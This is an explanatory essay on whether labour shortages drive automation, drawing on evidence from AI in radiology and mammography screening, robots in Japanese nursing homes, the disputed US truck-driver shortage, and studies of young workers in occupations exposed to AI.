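The early case for AI in radiology rested on its expected performance rather than on a shortage of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within ten years at most. He later explained that he meant only image analysis.

US regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet the number of American radiologists grew by about 10 per cent in the decade after Hinton's prediction. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to grow another 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

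The number of radiologists is a poor test of AI's effect, though. Training places limit how many people can become radiologists, so if AI reduced demand for them, pay and vacancies would probably fall long before their number did. Pay is still rising and many jobs remain open. Growth in scanning has more than offset whatever work AI has saved, but nobody knows how much radiologists would earn if hospitals had no AI.

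AI has had so little effect partly because radiologists do much more than read scans. Inside Story cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. In the British census, the figure was 48 per cent, including time spent reading scans with trainees. Payment rules also limit AI's effect. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as does Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes.

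Even for reading scans, many British radiology departments have noticed little benefit from AI. Three-quarters of British departments now use it, but only about a fifth say it has reduced their workload. Among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters report no effect. One radiologist said AI slowed down work on strokes because they had to check its findings, often concluded they were wrong, and then had to explain this in the report. The census collected these impressions but did not time anyone's work.

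AI can also add to the work. Among departments using tools that speed up the scanner, more said their workload had risen than fallen. The college suggests that faster scanning produces more images for radiologists to read. Tractors had a similar effect on farms where they let growers plant more land but people still picked the crop by hand.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

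Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table's group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the other figures come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and epocrates, a medical reference service.

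| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. So without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped many of those women, but some might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI did not make screening worse and reasonable evidence that it made screening better.

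The workload figure comes from an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, published in 2023, which found that AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the research, reports that about 90 per cent of the mammograms went to one reader instead of two. At that rate, a hundred mammograms would take about 110 readings instead of 200, which explains the reduction.

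Most of that saving is available only where two people read every mammogram. Korea's national programme uses a single reader, so AI has no second reading to remove. In a trial there, AI still raised cancer detection by about 14 per cent, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Gommers told ecancer that the Swedish results do not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Even so, a programme that needs 44 per cent fewer readings may also need fewer readers. Suppose a screening programme needs 100 full-time readers and has 68, the same proportion as in UK radiology as a whole. With AI it would need about 56, which is 12 fewer than it already has. The second premise of the shortage argument is weak because AI could do some of the work of existing readers as well as all the work of the missing ones.

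For now, those 12 readers would probably read other scans instead, because hospitals have plenty waiting. American hospitals are buying AI to handle more scans rather than to replace the people who read them, according to a MedScout market report summarized in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

### Towards mammograms that no radiologist reads

*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites that is using AI in place of the second mammogram reader. In an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI working alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

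In September 2026 the German company Vara received European certification for a system that can report mammograms that are clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) explains that the system sends all other mammograms to radiologists. If its performance at a site drifts outside set limits, it can stop clearing mammograms there.

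Some employers already want to replace radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" once the rules allow it. According to the Radiology Business article *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, this would save money on radiologists, who have become more expensive as demand for scans has risen. This is induced innovation, and it extends to jobs that hospitals have managed to fill.

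Radiologists who keep their jobs could also lose income. American breast radiologists are now paid mostly by the volume of work they do, much as piece-rate workers are. Wendie Berg, a physician, suggested that combining this system with autonomous AI could bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" (*Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

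AI that clears the easy cases could lower the hourly pay of radiologists who are paid per scan. A hypothetical radiologist earns $10 per mammogram and reads 60 easy ones at a minute each and 40 hard ones at three minutes each, making $1,000 in three hours, or about $333 an hour. If AI clears the easy ones, the radiologist makes $400 in two hours, or $200 an hour, unless the employer raises the rate for hard cases, as Ventura's lemon growers did for slow orchards.

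So far AI has mainly changed radiologists' work and helped some departments keep up with demand. In breast screening it can already replace a large share of human readings. Large trials provide good evidence of AI's accuracy, but the evidence on jobs is much weaker. A useful test would compare staffing and pay at hospitals that bought AI with those at similar hospitals that did not.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

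Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, some 570,000 more than it had in 2022. Like the British figure for radiologists, this is an estimate of need. But Japanese nursing homes also have many unfilled jobs, with several openings for each person looking for care work.

Low pay is one reason Japan is short of care workers. They earned about 303,000 yen a month in 2024, compared with an average of 386,000 yen across all industries. A nursing home can't easily pay more, because the government sets the fees it receives under long-term care insurance. Higher pay would probably attract more people, but taxpayers, residents or people who pay insurance premiums would have to cover the cost.

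Japan's government also controls how many care workers can come from abroad. It admitted small numbers from 2008 under trade agreements with Indonesia, the Philippines and later Vietnam. It opened its trainee programme to care work in 2017 and created a broader work visa in 2019. Ageing explains much of the scarcity, but the government's decisions on fees and visas have made it worse.

During the 2010s the national and prefectural governments subsidized robots for nursing homes. Some help staff lift residents, and others alert staff if a resident tries to get out of bed. In this case the labour shortage clearly came before most of the machines.

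In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, a 2021 working paper, Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used a survey of nursing homes to study how robots affect staffing. They relied on differences in robot subsidies between prefectures, because a generous subsidy makes a home more likely to buy robots but should not otherwise affect its staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because a well-run home may be better both at buying equipment and at keeping staff.

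The economists found that homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload. Some nurses may have welcomed the change despite the lower pay if it meant fewer tiring shifts.

The result depends on the subsidies being unrelated to staffing problems. If prefectures with the worst shortages offered the most money, or gave nursing homes other help at the same time, the estimates would mix the effects of robots with those of local conditions.

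*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a 2025 follow-up by the same economists, tracked homes over time. Homes that adopted robots again had more staff and kept them longer, especially when the robots were for monitoring. Care workers shifted their effort towards tasks that need human contact, and the homes used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure sores. This is encouraging, but the homes that bought robots may already have been improving.

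The anthropologist James Wright reached a less favourable conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan*, a 2023 book based on fieldwork in a care home. Staff there tried a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a small humanoid robot, but moving, cleaning and supervising the machines used up time the robots were supposed to save. One home can't show what happens on average, but Wright's account helps explain why monitors, which need less handling, seem to do better than lifting robots.

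Staffing rules also made it difficult to replace workers. Nursing homes generally had to employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, however many robots they had. In 2024 the government relaxed this rule for some private homes that use technology to raise productivity, allowing 0.9 workers for every three residents. A qualifying home with 90 residents could meet the minimum with 27 staff instead of 30.

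The robots in these studies changed care jobs and seem to have made them easier to fill. The evidence is stronger than that for most claims about robots and labour shortages, but it comes from one country and from a period when the law stopped homes from replacing many of their staff.

### The disputed shortage of truck drivers

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the industry's main trade group, has reported a driver shortage for most of the past 40 years. Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage* (2019) cites an ATA forecast that firms would be 174,000 drivers short by 2026. Another ATA forecast put the shortfall at 160,000 by 2028. According to Lockridge's *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage* (2019), an association of drivers who own their trucks replies that the industry's real shortage is of decent pay and treatment.

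In their 2019 article *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, Burks and Monaco tested the ATA's claim with national data. They found signs of a tight market, including lower unemployment among truck drivers than in some comparable occupations. But people moved into and out of truck driving as pay changed, much as they do in other jobs. The article concluded, in a passage quoted by the trucking magazine Overdrive, that the market "appears to work as well as any other blue-collar labor market".

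The ATA replied that the shortage was mostly confined to long-distance truckload firms, which carry full trailers for other companies. These firms employ only about a fifth of tractor-trailer drivers, so a shortage among them might not show up in national figures. Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023), in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, therefore studied this part of the industry and found short-term shortages that normal market changes ended, but no convincing evidence of a long-term one.

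Slow training might explain a decades-long shortage of radiologists, but it can't explain one of truck drivers, because a course for the necessary licence takes six or seven weeks. In Minnesota in 2022, the course cost about $6,000 at a community college.

Burks and colleagues also looked for the rise in relative pay that a shortage should bring. Since about 2000, workers in long-distance trucking have nearly always earned less per hour than workers in home building, a common alternative for truck drivers. The comparison is rough because the figures include some office staff. The government publishes vacancies by industry, not by occupation, so nobody can count unfilled driving jobs directly.

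### Why firms put up with drivers leaving

Long-distance truckload firms clearly do have high turnover. Drivers spend long periods away from home, and many soon quit. Burks and colleagues argue that firms accept this because preventing it would cost more. Firms could pay drivers enough to make up for the conditions, or send trucks out of their way to get drivers home regularly, but either would raise costs, and customers can switch to a cheaper firm.

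A hypothetical trucking firm has 100 drivers, of whom 90 leave each year. Recruiting and training a replacement costs $8,000, so turnover costs $720,000 a year. If raising everyone's annual pay by $8,000 cut the number who leave to 20, the firm would save $560,000 on turnover but spend $800,000 more on wages, so it keeps pay where it is. Its managers must find 90 new drivers every year, which feels like a shortage even if every truck has a driver.

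This resembles the explanation for unfilled nursing jobs at hospitals that would not raise pay. If a trucking firm has trucks without drivers and would hire more drivers at current pay, it has a labour shortage in the sense used for harvests. But the firm has chosen its pay and conditions, although competition with other firms makes it hard to choose differently.

Burks and colleagues expect that trucks that drive themselves only part of the time could make driver turnover worse. One possible reason is that a more expensive truck costs more to send out of its way, so a firm would have less incentive to get its driver home.

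### Freight without drivers

Driverless trucks would end the turnover problem. They would also appeal to firms that have no trouble recruiting, because they would save wages and could keep going when a human driver would legally have to rest. Complaints about a driver shortage are much older than driverless trucks, but this does not prove that a shortage led anyone to develop them.

In spring 2025 Aurora Innovation began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, although the observer did not drive. Aurora planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026.

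Fleets of that size are too small to show up in national employment figures. Burks and colleagues estimate that general long-distance truckload firms employed about 313,000 drivers in 2022. If 500 driverless trucks each did the work of two people by running for longer, they would replace about 0.3 per cent of those drivers. The effect on jobs can therefore only be forecast for now, but the evidence against a lasting driver shortage is fairly strong.

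A driverless truck takes over the whole long-distance drive, unlike AI that helps a radiologist or a monitor that helps a care worker. People would still load it, maintain it and perhaps drive the last few miles, but those jobs may go to different people in different places. Like growers who rely on H-2A crews, trucking firms with high turnover could switch to machines without dismissing anyone. The firm in the example loses 90 drivers a year, so it could replace most of its workforce within a year if it stopped recruiting.

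## Claims that whole economies need AI because workers are scarce

Technology executives now argue that whole economies need AI because workers are scarce. The numbers in these claims are much larger and harder to check than those for radiology, elder care or trucking, where researchers can at least check vacancies, pay and training.

### The claims of Huang and Bezos

At a trade show in Las Vegas in January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described robots as "AI immigrants" that could do work people no longer want, according to Tom's Hardware. Firstpost reports that he put the shortage of workers at "tens of millions", blamed it on ageing populations, and said that a growing economy hires more people. Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as ‘AI immigrants’* (2026) quotes him as saying that "having robots will create jobs". Elon Musk often makes a similar case.

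Nvidia makes the chips that run AI, so Huang has the same interest in the argument as the manufacturers who advertised tomato harvesters. Some of the company's figures are also hard to believe. Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, its account of a talk Huang gave in Davos, puts the US shortage of nurses at roughly 5 million, which is more than the number of registered nurses working in the country. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"*, reports that Rev Lebaredian, a vice-president of Nvidia, said in December 2026 that US manufacturers had 3.8 million unfilled jobs and builders 300,000. US factories employ fewer than 13 million people, so more than a fifth of their jobs would have to be empty. The manufacturing figure looks more like a forecast of future hiring than a count of current vacancies.

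These claims all leave out pay. In the invented farm district from the first section, a raise of 30 cents an hour ended the shortage. Higher pay could likewise make a shortage of tens of millions of workers much smaller.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told a conference in Paris in June 2026 that AI "is going to create a labour shortage", which makes the shortage a result of AI rather than a reason to adopt it. BNN Bloomberg's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026) reports his reasoning that people have endless things they want to do and AI will remove barriers that now stop them. If he is right, employers will compete for workers and pay will rise.

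The two executives are describing different kinds of technology. In Acemoglu's theory of labour scarcity, a machine that stands in for missing workers reduces what one more worker adds to output, whereas AI that makes employers want more people has to increase it. An economy can contain both kinds, but Huang claims both effects for robots. In September 2026 he also predicted that AI would create "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, some in skilled trades (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). If tens of millions of workers are already missing, new jobs make the shortage worse unless robots take over more jobs than they create.

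### Ageing countries installed more robots

Much better evidence for the economy-wide argument comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared the growth of industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the expected change, between 1990 and 2025, in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They included expected changes because a company buying a robot has to think about the next decade or so.

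Countries that were ageing faster installed more robots. The ratio was rising by about 0.2 more in Germany than in the United States. In the main estimate, that difference adds three robots per thousand industrial workers over the period, about half the actual gap between the two countries. Ageing alone accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot installation among the 60 countries.

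Robots could also have affected ageing. If a country's factories offer good jobs, young immigrants may come and lower its average age. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the analysis using only the ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption could not have affected. The estimate hardly changed. Ageing before 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, which suggests that companies were responding to the workforce they had or expected. Ageing countries also obtained more patents for automation technology. Within the United States, areas that aged faster had more firms that install robots.

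This is strong evidence that a shortage of workers can lead companies to automate, and it covers far more places than the harvest studies. But it supports a narrower claim than Huang's.

The effect comes from the age mix of the workforce, not its size. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for ageing, population growth or decline made no difference to robot adoption. They argue that people under about 56 do most of the manual work in factories, so when there are fewer of them relative to older people, their pay rises and robots become a better investment. Ageing had no such effect on purchases of computers or hand-operated machine tools.

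Their explanation fits welding robots better than AI systems that draft letters. In their model, older workers specialize in support work away from the production line, and ageing makes these workers more plentiful and cheaper to hire. By that logic, an ageing country would have less reason to automate its offices. Nobody seems to have repeated the 60-country comparison for generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code.

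In the model, the effect of robots on pay depends on why a country adopts them. If it develops and adopts robots because its own workers have become scarce, their pay never ends up lower than it was before the scarcity. In the invented district, for example, pay rose from $1.30 to $1.50 after the factory opened, then fell only to $1.40 with the machine. But if a country adopts robots because technology has advanced elsewhere, both pay and employment can fall.

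Suppose the factory never opens, and the district has 850 pickers earning $1.30 an hour and no vacancies. A foreign company then offers a machine that does a picker's work for $1.20 an hour. Pay falls to $1.20, 50 people stop picking, and machines do the work of 100 pickers. There was no shortage of pickers before the machines arrived, and those who remain are worse off than they were at the start.

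The United States is ageing more slowly than most rich countries, so some of its robots probably belong to this second case. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that one more robot per thousand US workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Generative AI resembles the second case even more closely, because its suppliers sell the same systems at the same time to countries with and without labour shortages.

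### Is AI going where workers are scarce?

If employers were adopting AI because workers are scarce, they should be using it most in occupations with many vacancies and fast-rising pay. Good figures that match AI use with vacancies in each occupation are hard to find. Researchers more often measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up.

Schaal used AI models to score about 19,000 work tasks on features that should make them easy or hard to automate, such as how much digital data exists about them. Managers, scientists and engineers scored as the most exposed. People in maintenance, farming and construction scored as the least exposed, although employers most often say they can't find people for these kinds of work. Exposure also rose with pay. The index is meant to show what AI could eventually automate, so it doesn't measure how much people use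 AI now. But Schaal's scores agree fairly well with an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues, which matches records of what people ask Microsoft's AI assistant to do.

High pay gives an employer a reason to automate, but it doesn't show that workers have become harder to find. Rising pay is better evidence of that. Schaal cites research by David Autor and colleagues on the US labour market after the pandemic, when employers competed so hard for low-paid workers that about a third of a four-decade rise in wage inequality disappeared within three years. Scarcity was therefore greatest in low-paid jobs, which are less exposed to AI than well-paid ones.

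Payroll records show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million US employees each month and finds little difference in pay trends between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Software developers aged 22 to 25 are a partial exception, because for a while their pay grew faster than that of older developers. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs, so some increases may not appear in the records.

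In the United States at least, there doesn't appear to be an economy-wide labour shortage. The same records show that hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022, in work more exposed to AI and in work less exposed to it. In a general shortage, employers would be trying to hire more people, and workers with plenty of offers would be changing jobs more often.

The argument from scarcity may be stronger for factories and building sites. Lebaredian described robots that move containers in warehouses and help to assemble cars, and AI that guides the drivers of heavy machinery. Such machines could relieve real shortages of manual workers. But offices adopted AI first, probably more because it was easier to use there than because workers were scarce. Software can work with text and code immediately, while a robot has to handle physical objects.

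### Young workers in exposed jobs

In the first version of their study, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. That estimate adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. The 2026 version uses a simpler comparison and has data up to June 2026.

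They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent.

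The fall came from reduced hiring, as young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and older workers' employment grew. This contrast is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

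Other findings in the study make the cause less certain. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates' job prospects may have worsened for a reason other than AI. Alternatively, AI may be good at the kind of knowledge taught at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

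The trends also began to diverge before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on others early in the pandemic and then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, and this reversal was complete by late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the decline then continued for more than three years, so a return to normal can't explain all of it.

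The payroll company's clients are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large national survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of their results, traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

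Other researchers have proposed causes unrelated to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same gap after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work made employers less willing to take on beginners, and in their data it explains much of the link with AI. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 points to 15. The two studies use different records and define junior workers differently, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

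The newest public data come from *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026). Meng and Chen calculate how much more young workers' employment fell in exposed jobs than in other jobs, then subtract the same difference for older workers. The results below are converted from logarithms.

| Data | Latest figures | Relative fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs |
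|---|---|---|
| Employers' records, by industry | End of 2025 | 16% |
| Household survey, by occupation | September 2026 | 12% |
| Household survey, giving small groups equal weight | September 2026 | 2%, possibly due to chance |

Meng and Chen then used the employers' records to study earlier periods. The same industries showed a relative fall of 15 per cent during the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and of 18 per cent after the 2008–2009 recession. Generative AI can't have caused either fall. Beginners in these industries seem to do badly whenever employers cut back on hiring. But in both earlier periods older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, which did not happen this time. There has also been no recession of that kind since 2022, so an ordinary downturn doesn't fully explain the recent fall.

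Studies of employers that adopted AI should be better evidence than measures of exposure, but their results conflict. Schaal cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that US firms adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22 per cent. Meng and Chen cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no such decline linked to adoption. They also cite a study in which firms using an AI coding assistant hired more junior software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on total employment, and a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff.

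Young Americans are probably finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI, though estimates of how much harder vary widely. AI is a plausible cause, but researchers don't yet have the evidence to separate its effect from that of everything else that has happened since 2020.

The shortage argument fits this evidence poorly, whatever caused the fall in hiring. If young applicants had become scarce, employers should have raised starting pay, but starting pay for young people shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Pay can be slow to change, but the lack of a clear pay pattern, together with the fall in hiring, suggests that employers wanted fewer beginners. As in trucking, companies can cut jobs without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer people, and the loss falls on those they would otherwise have hired.

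### How AI differs from a harvester

A tomato harvester could do only one job in one crop, so displaced pickers could still look for work in lemons or lettuce. A single AI system can write advertisements, answer customers and check accounts, so someone who loses one kind of office work may find that employers need fewer people for other kinds too. In late 2022, about 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI.

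Growth in less exposed occupations has so far made up for most of the loss, so total employment in this age group was only about 2 per cent lower by June 2026. But a young person who trained as an accountant and now works in a warehouse counts as employed in these figures.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models what could happen if many people needed new work at once. In the model, AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of all work, and displaced workers must pass through a retraining system with limited places. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. If it takes 4.4 years, 26 per cent do, although AI eventually does the same amount of work. At the peak, the faster path displaces almost 9 per cent of the workforce in a year, compared with under 3 per cent on the slower path.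 The queue for retraining grows, and so many people then enter the remaining occupations at once that pay there falls for a time.

These results come from a model and depend on how quickly governments and firms can add training places. California's tomato growers switched to machines about as quickly as in the model's faster path, but their switch affected tens of thousands of seasonal workers in one crop. The model applies a similar pace to over a third of all work.

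Cost is another difference. The tomato harvester became a good investment largely because pickers' pay rose. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that AI is getting cheaper to run. An employer who decided against it one year may therefore buy it the next, even if pay hasn't changed. As with the $1.20 machine in the invented district, this can happen without any scarcity of workers.

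AI can also spread without the long preparation that harvesters required. The tomato harvester needed a new tomato variety, willing canners and suitable fields, whereas office AI works with the documents and programs a company already has. Robots may also become easier to introduce. Nvidia says its GR00T 2 model can learn a task from five demonstrations and then succeed 95 per cent of the time, though a robot that fails once in 20 attempts would still need someone nearby.

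Employers still have to reorganize jobs around AI. Schaal cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that AI could take over some tasks in most occupations but all the tasks in very few. Reorganizing jobs may be the nearest equivalent to breeding a tomato that machines could harvest, and it could slow the spread of AI considerably. Rules can also slow it, as they have in radiology.

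Ownership may concentrate in a different place with AI than with the tomato harvester, which favoured large growers. Marciniak cites research by Babina and colleagues showing that US firms that invested heavily in AI grew faster, that the largest firms gained most, and that their industries became more concentrated. Still, a small firm can rent AI by the month and pay only for what it uses, which should make it easier to compete with large ones.

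The suppliers are a bigger concern. A public university held the patent on the tomato harvester and licensed it to a manufacturer. By contrast, companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2024, and few can afford the chips and data centres needed to train the most advanced ones. Some of those companies also own the cloud services that smaller developers rent and the software through which customers use AI. Freely available models and falling costs give customers more choice, which limits the suppliers' power. If that power lasts, though, more of the gain from replacing workers could go to a handful of AI companies instead of to employers or their customers.

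### Would the workers AI displaces slow down further automation?

San, who found that inventors patented more harvest machines after the braceros left, applies the same theory to AI. If scarce labour encourages automation, plentiful labour should discourage it. When AI replaces workers, more people look for jobs or pay falls, which reduces the reward for inventing more AI. Automation would then limit both its own growth and the unemployment it causes.

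In the invented district, pickers earned $1.50 an hour after the factory opened. An invention that could do their work for $1.30 would have saved growers 20 cents an hour. Once the first machine had brought pay down to $1.40, the same invention would save only 10 cents. In a real case from the 1970s, California's growers put off new harvest machines because migrant workers were plentiful.

Falling pay could do little to restrain automation with AI. It reduces the gain from the next machine, but a machine that costs 70 cents is still worth buying when pay has fallen from $1.50 to $1.40. If the cost of AI falls faster than pay, employers will keep automating.

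It also requires that pay can fall. Freelance writers' monthly earnings dropped by about 5 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report*. But employers rarely cut salaries, and minimum wages set a floor. So far, employers have adjusted hiring rather than pay in US jobs exposed to AI, so replacing each remaining employee would save as much as before.

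To hold down pay in the jobs that AI might take next, displaced workers must also be able to do those jobs. A redundant bookkeeper can't make nurses cheaper to hire without first training for years. If a quarter of displaced workers leave the labour force, as in Levy Yeyati's faster case, that quarter doesn't hold down pay in any job.

San's argument applies only to technology that replaces workers. AI that helps employees do more is closer to San's example of a new fertilizer, so displaced workers who found jobs using such AI would increase demand for it.

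Automation can even raise pay. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker lowers pay, because it takes over tasks while saving little. A much cheaper machine makes the economy more productive, which can increase demand for the work people still do enough to raise their pay. Higher pay then gives other industries a reason to automate, the opposite of what San expects. This is probably the best theoretical support for Bezos's prediction, but it depends on AI leaving enough work that still needs people.
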